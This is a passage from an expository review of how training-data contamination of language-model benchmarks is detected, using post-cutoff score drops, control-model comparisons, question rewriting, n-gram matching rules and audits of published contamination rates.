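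By May 2024 the benchmark had 511 problems, the oldest from May 2023. GPT-4o's scores fell sharply on LeetCode problems released from November 2023 onward, just after its stated training cutoff. Scores also fell for a DeepSeek coding model on problems released after August 2023, and for Mistral's Codestral on those released after January 2024. Jain and colleagues concluded that the older problems were probably in the training data. A single change in the contests is unlikely to explain the drops, because they came at different times.

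The monthly scores are noisy, however. With 235 LeetCode problems over 13 months, or about 18 a month, a monthly score near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points. Difficulty also varies from month to month. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), the developers' report on their own models, notes that both those models and GPT-4-Turbo scored higher on LeetCode contests from July and August, and warns of possible contamination. But a rise shared by two companies' models could also mean that those contests were easier.

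*LeetCodeDataset* (2025) has a clearer case of such drift. Its 256 test problems all came out after July 1, 2024, and the scores of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Max rose and fell together from month to month. The researchers attribute this mainly to changing difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 solved 78% of the easy problems and 14% of the hard ones, so if a tenth of the problems changed from easy to hard, its score would fall by more than 6 points without any contamination.

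One remedy is to subtract the drift. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, took a later version of LiveCodeBench, with 1,055 problems, and compared each model with control models whose cutoffs came after most or all of the problems. The controls may have trained on the problems too, but they have no reason to do worse right after another model's cutoff. The estimate is:

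jump = (model's score before − after) − (controls' score before − after)

Suppose a model's pass rate falls from 50% to 30% at its cutoff, while the controls fall from 80% to 69%. Of the model's 20-point drop, 11 points are probably due to harder problems, and the remaining 9 are the jump. Zhang and Stadie used the problems from the 160 days on either side of each cutoff, about 200 on each side for GPT-4o.

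| Model | Stated cutoff | Jump at the cutoff (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 9.0 (significant) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 9.5 (significant) |
| GPT-5-Mini | May 2024 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | July 2024 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 (significant) |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | December 2024 | −0.2 |

Zhang and Stadie also tested the first two models at each other's cutoffs and at four other dates, and found significant jumps only at each model's own cutoff. This is good evidence of contamination, and better than the original monthly curves. But those two models are from 2024, and the newer ones show no clear jump. A moderate effect is still possible in the newer models, since the 95% intervals for GPT-5-Mini and Kimi-K2 both extend to about 7 points.

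The GPT-5 result is a reason for caution about the method. By the formula, GPT-5 held up much better on the newer problems than its controls did, which contamination of GPT-5 can't explain. GPT-5 and its controls must have responded differently to some change in the problems, but the subtraction is valid only if they respond alike. A difference in the opposite direction would look like contamination.

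### Can a drop occur when nothing has leaked?

Zhang and Stadie found that models can do better on older problems than on newer ones even without contamination. They used ForecastBench, a running series of questions about future events, and kept only questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised them. Four of the five leading models still did significantly better on the older half of the questions than on the newer half, measured against the forecasts of a human crowd. The likely reason is that a model's knowledge becomes more out of date as time passes after its cutoff.

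The problem runs deeper than a shortage of data. Before the cutoff, a tester observes only one quantity:

observed error = honest error − reduction due to leakage

An observed error of 0.15 might come from a model that has memorised no outcomes, or from one whose error would be 0.25 without memorisation. More questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely but could not distinguish these cases. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't do so, so a tester needs outside information, such as a suitable control model or the assumption that ability without leakage doesn't jump at the cutoff. Equal scores before and after the cutoff also don't show that a model is uncontaminated, because leakage on the older problems could offset their greater difficulty.

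Stale knowledge probably matters less for programming puzzles than for forecasting, since a sorting problem doesn't depend on the news. In forecasting, Zhang and Stadie used other companies' models as controls and found no significant jump for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 at each model's own cutoff. A second comparison did find a jump for GPT-5.5. It used forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models had submitted before the outcomes were known, so those forecasts could not contain leaked answers. The jump at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff was 0.078 in squared-error units (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, so I would not rely on the exact size, but the result suggests that recall still affects some recent models' scores.

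### Proofs and interactive problems

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each attempt proofs for 145 problems from six mathematics competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. All three models had lower mean and median marks on problems released after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. Ma and colleagues say this could mean contamination or a weaker ability to handle new problems.

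It could also reflect the mix of competitions. The models scored highest on the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates (3.09 on average), and lowest on the tests that select the US olympiad team (1.26). The Putnam accounts for 36 of the 116 problems from 2022 to 2024 but none of the 29 from 2025, while the share from the team selection tests rises from 10% to 21%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose cutoff is at the start of 2025, this change alone would lower the average on the newer problems. Comparing each competition only with its own earlier years would correct for this, but would leave about six new problems per competition.

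A more recent comparison by release date found no abrupt change in pass rates. In *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 322 programming problems that require a program to obtain hidden information by asking questions. For each year, they averaged a model's pass rate over all problems released in that year or later. For six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, this average changed gradually as the starting year advanced.

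This is weak evidence against contamination, because the averages overlap. For example, a model might pass 50% of problems in each of the first nine years and 30% in the tenth, which falls after its cutoff. If every year had the same number of problems, the average would be 48% from the first year onward, 46% from the sixth, 43% from the eighth, 40% from the ninth and 30% in the tenth alone. The sudden 20-point drop would look like a decline that steepens towards the end. Separate averages for each year, or better, each month, would show a break more clearly.

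The main tests in *InteractBench* were zero-shot, but Li and colleagues also tried adding a solved example to the prompt. With five attempts per problem, this raised the success rate from 70.5% to 71.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 12.1% to 14.3% for the weaker Qwen3-14B. They did not split these gains by problem date, so we can't tell whether contamination affected the gains.

### Rewriting the questions

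The most direct challenge to the whole approach is *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), which argues that whether a drop appears depends heavily on how the questions were written, even when the underlying material stays the same.

The researchers started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from these papers into questions that need at least five steps of reasoning and have one definite answer. One asks for an explicit bound that guarantees a certain kind of stability in a sequence. After filtering and human checks, 1,643 questions remained. They tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Meta, with cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025.

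Averaged over the eight models and two subjects, accuracy was 2.19 points higher on questions from papers posted after the cutoff (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78). Most of the rise was in physics, where all eight models scored higher on the newer questions, by an average of 3.6 points. In mathematics the average rise was 0.8 points, and two models scored lower.

The interval is too narrow, because it treats the 16 results as independent although all eight models answered the same questions. More importantly, contamination can't explain a rise, so something else must have favoured the newer questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which make easier questions. If so, the easier questions could have hidden a real drop of a few points.

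They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same sort of papers by removing five key terms from each abstract. On 400 of their own papers, scores did drop after the cutoff, by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout and 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These drops are too small to mean much individually, because with about 1,000 blanks on each side of the cutoff, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, and it is larger if blanks in the same abstract tend to be right or wrong together. Three older models had bigger drops, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, on abstracts from RealMath, an earlier set of mathematics questions. Even those could partly reflect unfamiliar new terminology rather than memory of the particular abstracts.

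The experiment on programming problems is more informative. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the story, names and test values but keeping the algorithm needed to solve them. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about finding two weights with a given total. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop on the original problems, but they showed no clear drop on the rewritten ones.

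Rewriting multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia also reduced the drop but did not always remove it. GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 2.7 to 0.6, while GPT-4's drop of 1.0 became a rise of 2.8. Some drop is expected whatever the wording, since a model can't know about events that happened after its training.

**Tracing answers to documents.** The researchers also looked for a mechanism, using OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a model whose training data is public. They chose 40 papers known to be in that data and wrote one fill-in-the-blank question and one reasoning question for each. Then they calculated influence scores, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if training had given slightly more weight to a particular document. In symbols, the influence of a document z on an answer is approximately

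I(z) ≈ −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where ∇f is the direction in which changing the weights makes the answer more likely, ∇L(z) is the direction that makes the model worse at predicting the document, and the matrix in the middle corrects for how sensitive the model is to changes in different directions. A document scores high if learning it pushes the weights in a direction that also favours the answer.

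Among 10,000 training documents, the source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions (31 of 40) and 17.5% of the reasoning questions (7 of 40). It ranked in the top three for all of the fill-in-the-blank questions and 25% of the reasoning questions. These differences are large even for such a small sample. But a fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the abstract word for word, so some of the match may come from the shared text rather than recall of the missing terms. The 17.5% rate is also far above the 0.01% expected by chance, so the reasoning questions still had some connection to their sources.

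### Is the drop unreliable, or does rewriting hide it?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the post-cutoff drop is a fragile signal that needs support from other methods. They do not claim that a model without a drop is uncontaminated. The OLMo experiment shows why, because its reasoning questions came from papers that were certainly in the training data.

Their results also fit a more favourable view of the method, in which the drop detects recall of wording, which rewriting prevents. The LiveCodeBench experiment supports this view. The rewritten problems need the same algorithms as the originals, so if GPT-4o's performance had dropped because later problems were harder, it should have dropped on the rewritten ones too. It apparently didn't, which makes difficulty a less likely cause of the original drop and contamination a more likely one. Zhang and Stadie similarly interpret rewriting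 as reducing how much leaked information a model can extract.

The level of the scores, as well as their trend, could distinguish the two views. If recall of wording caused the drop, rewriting should lower the scores on older problems and leave those on newer problems about the same. If rewriting just added noise, or made some problems easier, the scores could change on older or newer problems. Zhang and colleagues base their argument on the trend.

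I think the second view is more convincing for code, but neither is established for the research papers. The reasoning questions there differ from the fill-in-the-blank questions in difficulty and type of answer as well as wording, and the date drift is about as large as the effects in question. If a model's scores drop at its own cutoff and control models show no such drop, that is fairly good evidence that its older scores are inflated. The absence of a drop is much weaker evidence that they are not, particularly if a language model wrote or reworded the questions.

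### How reliable are stated cutoffs?

All of these comparisons depend on the model's training cutoff, which developers often give only roughly. Many give a month, and for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B Zhang and Stadie could find only a year, 2026. When a developer gives no date, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date. This is safe for picking clean problems but poor for detecting contamination, because some problems that the model never saw then count as old.

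Even an exact cutoff date doesn't cleanly separate the problems a model has seen from those it hasn't. Web pages take time to be copied and to reach a training set, so problems from the last weeks before the cutoff may be missing from the training data. Problems from after the cutoff can get in through later training. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. Roberts and colleagues suspect the same of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which might explain why its performance on newer problems is slightly associated with their presence on GitHub.

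Simple arithmetic shows how this blurs the result. Let g be the boost in pass rate from having seen a problem, a the share of older problems that the model saw, and b the share of newer ones. Then:

drop due to contamination = g × (a − b)

If seeing a problem in training adds 20 points to a model's score, and the model saw 70% of the older problems and 10% of the newer ones, its score drops by 12 points from the older problems to the newer ones. If later training raises the share of newer problems it has seen to 50%, the drop shrinks to 4 points, although the model's overall score is more inflated. A small drop can therefore mean either little contamination or contamination of both older and newer problems.

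Testers can check how much a result depends on the assumed training cutoff by shifting that cutoff. Zhang and Stadie did this for GPT-5.5 and found that the results were mostly consistent with a single break in December 2025. For DeepSeek-V3-0324 on LiveCodeBench, the significant jumps came in April and May 2024, two to three months before the model's stated cutoff. They suggest that contest solutions from that spring had leaked into its training data more diffusely, and they do not count the result as a detection. Roberts and colleagues propose using the method to check whether a developer's stated cutoff is plausible.

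A cutoff is also of little use if the model can look up answers during the test. For *Test of Time*, Zhang and colleagues switched off web search and included open-weight models hosted by third parties, in case a developer's own service retrieved documents without users knowing. These models gave broadly the same results as the others.

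## Searching the training text for test questions and rescoring without them

A developer who still has a model's training text can search it for the test questions instead of relying on dates. The developer then usually scores the model only on the questions that were not found. Outsiders can do this only when the training text is public, so for most leading models they depend on what the developer chooses to report.

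The check has five steps:

1. Normalise the test questions and the training text, for example by deleting punctuation and capital letters, so that trivial differences don't hide a match.
2. Search for n-gram overlap, which means a run of n consecutive words or tokens that occurs in both.
3. Give each question a contamination score, such as the share of its words that lie in matching runs.
4. Choose a threshold and flag every question above it. The unflagged questions are the clean subset.
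5. Compare the model's score on the clean subset with its score on the whole benchmark.

Searching the training text takes a lot of computation but is feasible. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of open models, gives a search time of about seven hours on an estimated 1,500 processor cores. Deciding how much of a question has to match the training text is harder, and developers have done it in very different ways.

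### Five rules and one question

For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues flagged a question if any run of n words from it appeared in the training text. They set n between 8 and 13, most often 13, depending on how long a benchmark's questions were.

For PaLM, a 2022 model, Google flagged a question if at least 70% of the question's 8-grams occurred in the training text.

OpenAI changed its method for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company stripped out everything except letters and digits, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the training text.

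For Llama 2, Meta counted a token in a test question as contaminated if it was in a run of more than 10 tokens that also appeared in the training text. The two versions of the run could differ in up to four places after the first 10 tokens. Meta called a question "clean" if under 20% of its tokens were contaminated and "dirty" if at least 80% were.

*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) introduced the longest-match rule, which counts only the longest matching run and divides its length by the length of the question. This prevents a question from getting a high score because several unrelated documents each contain a small part of it.

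Suppose a benchmark includes this invented question, whose answer is 30:

```
A canal path is 3 kilometres long. Walking at a steady pace, Priya
covers 6 kilometres an hour. How many minutes does it take to walk
from one end to the other?
```

In one scenario, the training text includes a homework site with the same question and its answer, except that "Priya" has become "Omar" and "to walk" has become "to get". That page gives away the answer. In another scenario, the only match is a travel page about a tunnel, which happens to contain the question's last sentence but doesn't help answer it.

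The question has 32 words. If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, it contains 25 overlapping 8-grams. The homework page changes two words, which leaves matching runs of 12, 12 and 6 words, and the travel page has one matching run of 14. The table's longest-match rule uses a threshold of 11%, which Singh and colleagues chose for the largest Llama model on the maths benchmark GSM8K.

| Rule | Homework page (near-copy with the answer) | Travel page (one shared sentence) |
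|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: any 13-word run | Longest run is 12 words: not flagged | 14-word run: flagged |
| PaLM: 70% of 8-grams | 10 of 25 (40%): not flagged | 7 of 25 (28%): not flagged |
| GPT-4: three random 50-character strings | Longest match is 49 characters: not flagged | 1 of 76 possible strings matches: flagged about 4% of the time |
| Llama 2: matches with up to four differences | At least 94% of tokens: dirty | 44% of tokens: neither clean nor dirty |
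| Longest match, 11% threshold | 12 of 32 (38%): flagged | 14 of 32 (44%): flagged |

GPT-3's rule gets both pages wrong. PaLM's and Llama 2's rules rank the homework page as the more serious match, but PaLM's threshold is too high to flag it. The longest-match rule flags the homework page but scores the travel page higher, so any threshold low enough to flag the homework page also flags the travel page.

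This example makes Llama 2's tolerance for small differences look more useful than it is. When Singh and colleagues varied the number of permitted mismatches from zero to five on real benchmarks, the ranking of questions from least to most contaminated barely changed (rank correlations were all about 0.98 or higher). One likely reason is that the rule allows a word to be replaced but not inserted or deleted.

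Different rules can also produce very different results on real data. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) applied versions of PaLM's and Llama 2's rules to the training text instead of the test questions. For a benchmark based on CNN news stories, the PaLM version flagged 0.03% of the training text and the Llama 2 version flagged 15%.

### What OpenAI found for GPT-3

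OpenAI tried to remove the overlap between benchmarks and training text before it trained GPT-3. Its filter looked for 13-word runs shared with any benchmark and cut out each match along with the surrounding text. It ignored runs found in more than ten documents, since most of these were stock phrases or legal boilerplate. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues therefore measured the effect of the remaining overlap by comparing GPT-3's few-shot scores on whole benchmarks with its scores on their clean subsets.

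The paper's rule flagged more than half of the questions in about a quarter of the benchmarks. But removing the flagged questions changed the score by no more than 1% on 27 of the 42 tests listed in the appendix. The paper concluded that either its strict rule had greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect on performance.

But in 12 of those 27 tests, the rule flagged at most 8% of the questions, so removing them could hardly have changed the score. For example, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, GPT-3 got 86.2% of the flagged questions right and 79.2% of the others. But the rule flagged only 152 of the 10,042 questions, so removing them lowered the score by 0.1 points. If the rule missed many leaked questions, they stayed in the "clean" subset.

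The table below shows some of the scores that changed. DROP and QuAC are reading tests scored by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Translation is scored by BLEU, which measures similarity to a human translation.

| Test | Flagged | Whole score | Clean score | What the authors found in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 29% | 82.3 | 79.3 | Some of the web pages the question writers had used |
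| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 60% | 88.6 | 86.2 | 132 of the test's items, in a different format |
| DROP | 93% | 36.5 | 29.5 | The passages, without the questions or answers |
| QuAC | 99% | 44.3 | 54.1 | The passages, without the questions or answers |
| German-to-English translation | 25% | 43.0 | 40.8 | News snippets in one language, without translations |
| Anagrams (harder to unscramble without the flagged items) | 7% | 40.2 | 37.4 | Mostly trivial items, not real unscramblings |

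(The paper's main text gives 45% for Winograd, without explaining the difference from the appendix.)

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* marks GPT-3's PIQA and Winograd results with an asterisk to warn of possible contamination. It omits the results of five language-modelling tests because the training text contained almost all of the test material. It treats most of the other score changes as spurious. On DROP, for instance, the prompt already supplies the passage, so a model gains little from having seen the passage in training without the questions.

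The asterisk on PIQA may not have been needed either. A model 25 times smaller, which could memorise much less, had a similar drop in score on the clean subset. Brown and colleagues therefore suspected that the questions copied from web pages were easier, though they could not prove it. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) repeated the analysis for Google's own model and also found a lower clean score on PIQA. Only 93 of the 1,838 questions overlapped with the training text in both the goal and the solution, so a match in PIQA often doesn't include the answer.

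### Estimated performance gain

Singh and colleagues call the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the clean subset the estimated performance gain. Suppose a rule flags 40% of a benchmark's questions, and a model gets 80% of those right but only 60% of the rest. Its score on the whole benchmark is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 60 = 68%. The estimated performance gain is 68 − 60 = 8 points. In general:

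estimated performance gain = share flagged × (score on flagged questions − score on the rest)

The gain can therefore be small even when the model does far better on the flagged questions. In *Llama 2*, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 82.7% on humanities questions from the exam benchmark MMLU with at least 20% of their tokens contaminated, and 62.2% on the others. The difference was more than 20 points, but only 15% of the questions were in the first group, so the estimated gain was about 3 points.

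A rule that misses leaked questions makes this estimate too low. In the invented benchmark, suppose all of the flagged 40% had leaked, and a weaker rule catches only half of them. The "clean" subset now contains 20 leaked questions for every 60 that did not leak, and the model scores 65% on it. The estimated gain falls from 8 points to 3, although the true inflation is the same. Wrongly flagged questions are less of a problem. If they are typical of the questions that didn't leak, removing them makes the clean subset smaller and its score noisier but does not bias the estimate.

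The estimated performance gain is an estimate of dk in the earlier formula if the prompts contain demonstrations, and of d0 if they don't.

Suppose the 8 points came from a few-shot test, and that without demonstrations the same model gets 55% of the flagged questions and 50% of the rest right. Its zero-shot score is then 52%, and the estimated performance gain is 2 points. The in-context gain is 16 points on the whole benchmark (68 − 52) but 10 on the clean subset (60 − 50), so contamination may account for 6 of the 16 points. This calculation takes almost no extra work once a developer has flagged the questions. But Brown and colleagues give the clean scores only for few-shot prompts, and Singh and colleagues don't compare prompts with and without demonstrations, so we can't tell from either study whether contamination inflates what models appear to learn from their prompts.

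### Looking for the rule that matters most

Singh and colleagues compared four rules to find the one that flagged the questions on which models did suspiciously well. The rules were longest match, versions of PaLM's and Llama 2's rules, and a version of GPT-3's that counts the share of tokens in matching runs. They applied these to 13 benchmarks and seven models. Four models were from Meta's first Llama series, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three were from Pythia, a weaker series trained on a public collection of text called the Pile.

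They chose a separate threshold for each model and benchmark, because a low threshold flags questions for trivial matches such as "a mosaic with chips of". To choose it, they divided the estimated performance gain by its standard error:

z = estimated performance gain / (σ / √N)

σ is the standard deviation of the scores on individual questions, and N is the number of questions in the clean subset. They picked the threshold with the highest z. In the 8-point example, σ is about 0.47. With 600 clean questions, the standard error is 1.9 points and z is 4.2, which is strong evidence of a difference. With 30 clean questions, the standard error is 8.5 points, and the 8-point gain could easily be due to chance.

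The longest-match rule showed a significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for each of the other three rules. It was also the only rule that showed any significant gain on GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and MBPP (basic programming problems).

The estimated gains were much larger than developers had usually reported. For the largest Llama model, the gain was 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which language models used to do poorly, and 18 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It was at least 10 points on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The larger Pythia models gained only about 2 to 8 points on benchmarks where there was an effect. This is partly because the search flagged fewer questions in Pythia's training text, but the Llama models also gained more for each percentage point of a benchmark that was flagged.

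On COPA (everyday cause and effect) and SIQA (social situations), the rules could flag up to about half of the questions as overlapping with the training text, but no model had a significant gain. The SIQA result is fairly informative because the test has 1,900 questions. COPA has only 100, so a gain of several points could have gone unnoticed.

Singh and colleagues also found that requiring longer matches missed questions that seemed to matter. On PIQA, the PaLM-style rule found some overlap in 67.9% of questions with n = 8 and 33.8% with n = 10, and the estimated gain for the largest Llama model was lower with n = 10. Values of n above 8 did worse on almost every benchmark. Ignoring text that occurred only once in the training data also missed contamination. Singh and colleagues suggest that earlier reports found little effect because their matching rules were too strict. Brown and colleagues,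 by contrast, thought their rule flagged too much. Both could be right, since a 13-word rule can flag harmless passages and still miss a short question that leaked with its answer.

Choosing the threshold with the highest z tends to exaggerate the gain, because with many thresholds to try, one will probably look good by chance. This is a serious worry for HumanEval and MBPP, where the longest-match rule's best z averaged 2.6 and 2.3 among models with a significant result. It is less of a concern for Big Bench Hard, where the best z averaged 12.1 across the models. HumanEval has just 164 problems, so the 18-point figure is a rough estimate at best.

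Developers have adopted parts of the approach. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta scored questions by 8-gram overlap and chose each benchmark's threshold to maximise the significant gain. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) still flags questions by GPT-3's older 13-word rule, but repeats the search with several other rules, which at least shows whether the result depends on the choice of rule.

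### Are the flagged questions just easier?

The evidence so far is correlational, because it comes from comparing a model's scores on two sets of questions. The model may do better on flagged questions because they were in its training text, or because questions that appear on the web tend to be easy. A question about a widely known fact, for example, is more likely to be in the training text and is also easier to answer without having trained on the test.

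In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for problems equivalent to those in a Codeforces benchmark. Benchmark problems with lower difficulty ratings were more likely to have an equivalent, so even a model that had learned nothing from the equivalents would have done better on the problems that had one.

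The bias can also go the other way. GPT-4 answered 64% of the 39 flagged multiple-choice questions on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and 84% of the 61 unflagged ones. Seeing a question in training is unlikely to make a model so much worse at answering it, so the flagged questions were probably harder. This comparison would not show whether contamination also inflated the score on them.

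In *Llama 2*, Meta tried to guard against such differences by requiring a consistent pattern. It split each benchmark twice, at 20% and at 80% contaminated tokens, and reported an effect only if all four resulting groups differed significantly from the average in the expected direction. But the two groups in each split make up the whole benchmark, so if one is below average the other must be above it, and the four tests amount to two comparisons. More importantly, a benchmark whose most contaminated questions were also its easiest would pass both, even if contamination had no effect on scores.

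*HRM-Text* (2026) shows how hard such a pattern is to interpret. It applies Meta's test to a model with a billion parameters, which scored 81.1 on the clean subset of DROP and 84.2 on the rest. The difference is significant, but Brown and colleagues found only the passages from this reading test in GPT-3's training text, not the questions. The higher score could come from familiarity with the passages, from leaked questions, or from the questions outside the clean subset being easier.

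Comparing models of different sizes is more useful. If a small model with little capacity to memorise benefits as much as a large one, easy questions are a likely explanation, as with PIQA. Memorisation is more plausible if the gain grows with the model's size. In the Llama series, the gain grew on several benchmarks, including HumanEval, MATH and MMLU. It shrank on benchmarks where the large models already scored high, such as HellaSwag and PIQA. But larger models also improve more on some kinds of question than others, so a growing gain does not prove memorisation.

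A better comparison would keep the questions the same and change what the model had seen. *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues, 2023) comes close to this. It compares two models, one with extra training data, on the same questions, after excluding any that resembled the training examples. The difference in their scores measures what the model learned from the extra data apart from recall. Measuring the effect of a leak requires planting test questions in the training data, which takes far more resources than searching it.

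### Reworded questions and shrinking subsets

A search for matching words can't find a test question that has been paraphrased or translated. Hartill and colleagues give the example of a test question that asks for a tool for indicating air pressure and a training question that asks which weather instrument measures air pressure. The answer to both is "barometer", but the questions share no run of words longer than "air pressure". *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a recent family of open models, reports a search of their training data for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks and acknowledges that this would not find paraphrased or translated items.

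Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such searches miss. They used a model that represents texts as lists of numbers to find training problems similar in meaning to the test questions, and had another language model judge which were equivalent. They then ran existing filters on the equivalent pairs. GPT-3's 13-word rule caught 6.1% of the pairs for Codeforces and 0.1% of those for MBPP. GPT-4's 50-character rule caught 6.5% and 0.3%. All the filters together caught only 10.9% and 0.6%.

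These figures depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training problem as a duplicate even if it only poses a more general task or supplies the insight needed for the test problem. One of their MBPP examples, writing a function to flatten a nested list, is a standard programming exercise. A model that learned to do this from ordinary code has arguably practised the task without seeing the test question, so part of what the searches missed is task contamination. Singh and colleagues similarly note that, for factual questions, a model can only know a fact if the training text contained it in some form. A more sensitive search finds more reworded questions, but it also flags more of the material we would want a model to learn from.

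For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia shortlisted suspicious examples and had a language model judge whether each was a copy, a paraphrase or merely similar in style. Nvidia applied this check only to the data used after pre-training. The method can reduce contamination in a new model, but it depends on the judge's threshold for contamination.

At the other extreme, a rule can flag so many questions that too few remain for a reliable score. GPT-4's multiple-choice test for AP English Literature, an exam for US high school students, had 55 questions. The search flagged 45 of them, and GPT-4's score fell from 73% on the whole test to 60% on the remaining 10. With 10 questions, a single answer changes the score by 10 points and the standard error is about 15 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. GPT-3's 10-point rise on QuAC was based on just 38 questions.

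OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on GPT-4's exam results overall, because scores generally changed little without the test questions found in the training data, and rose about as often as they fell. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect across all the exams, but it can't rule out a moderate effect on any particular exam. OpenAI also did not check GPT-4's human feedback training data, reasoning that there was too little of it to contain many test questions.

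More questions would reduce the noise only if some of them are clean. Meta could not get a usable estimate for Llama 3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because even high thresholds flagged too much of the benchmark. In such cases, rescoring can't determine whether the heavy overlap between the training text and the test affected the model's score.

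## Reported contamination rates and why they disagree

Published contamination rates for SQuAD, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia passages, range from under 2% to 94%. A contamination rate is the share of a benchmark's questions that a particular rule flags when they are checked against a particular body of text. The two audits that produced these figures used different rules and different text, so both figures may be correct.

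### What the audits found

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a compressed index that can search 83 terabytes of web text for exact strings. They used it to check 24 benchmarks, sampling 1,000 questions from each of the larger ones. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character strings, with a new string starting at every word, and looked up each one. For reading tests, they used the passage instead of the question. A question counts as "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings appear in the text, and "suspicious" if between 20% and 80% do.

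Infini-gram mini searched the Pile, DCLM-baseline (a filtered selection from about ten years of web crawls) and recent snapshots from Common Crawl, which publishes a new crawl of the web most months. Its online bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, covers six crawls from January to June 2025 and none since.

The table gives the percentage of questions flagged. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a US mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software bugs to fix. The last three rows are historical because they describe text from 2023 or earlier. The row for 2020–2023 comes from *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023), which also quotes the figures for Llama 2 and GPT-3's figure for SQuAD.

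| Text searched | Rule for flagging a question | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | SQuAD | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (to 2020) | 80% of its 50-character strings | 13.2 | 1.4 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Same | 27.7 | 32.6 | 0 | 40.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Crawl of January 2025 | Same | 13.5 | 11.9 | 0 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
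| Crawl of May 2025 | Same | 11.7 | 4.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 74.2 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Crawl of June 2025 | Same | 9.2 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| History: web pages, October 2020 to October 2023 | Close match to the question plus its answer | 29.1 | 28.7 | 12.4 | – | – | – | – |
| History: Llama 2's training text (2023 report) | 80% of its tokens, small differences allowed | 11 | – | 8.4 | – | – | – | – |
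| History: GPT-3's training text (2020 report) | Any shared run of 8 to 13 words | – | – | 1.5 | 94 (version 2) | – | – | – |

Differences of a couple of percentage points mean little, because reported rates for the same benchmark and crawl can vary by that much. For GSM8K in the January 2025 crawl, Xu and colleagues report 5.5% in their main results and 7.6% (76 of 1,000 questions) in an appendix, while the bulletin lists 5.0%.

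The 11% contamination rate for MMLU counts only questions with at least 80% of their tokens in passages that match Llama 2's training text. Lowering the threshold to 20% raises the rate to over 16%.

In an older audit, from 2021, Dodge and colleagues searched C4, a cleaned web crawl that several developers have trained on. They looked for whole test inputs, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. According to Li and colleagues, contamination rates ranged from under 2% to over 50% across the benchmarks in GLUE.

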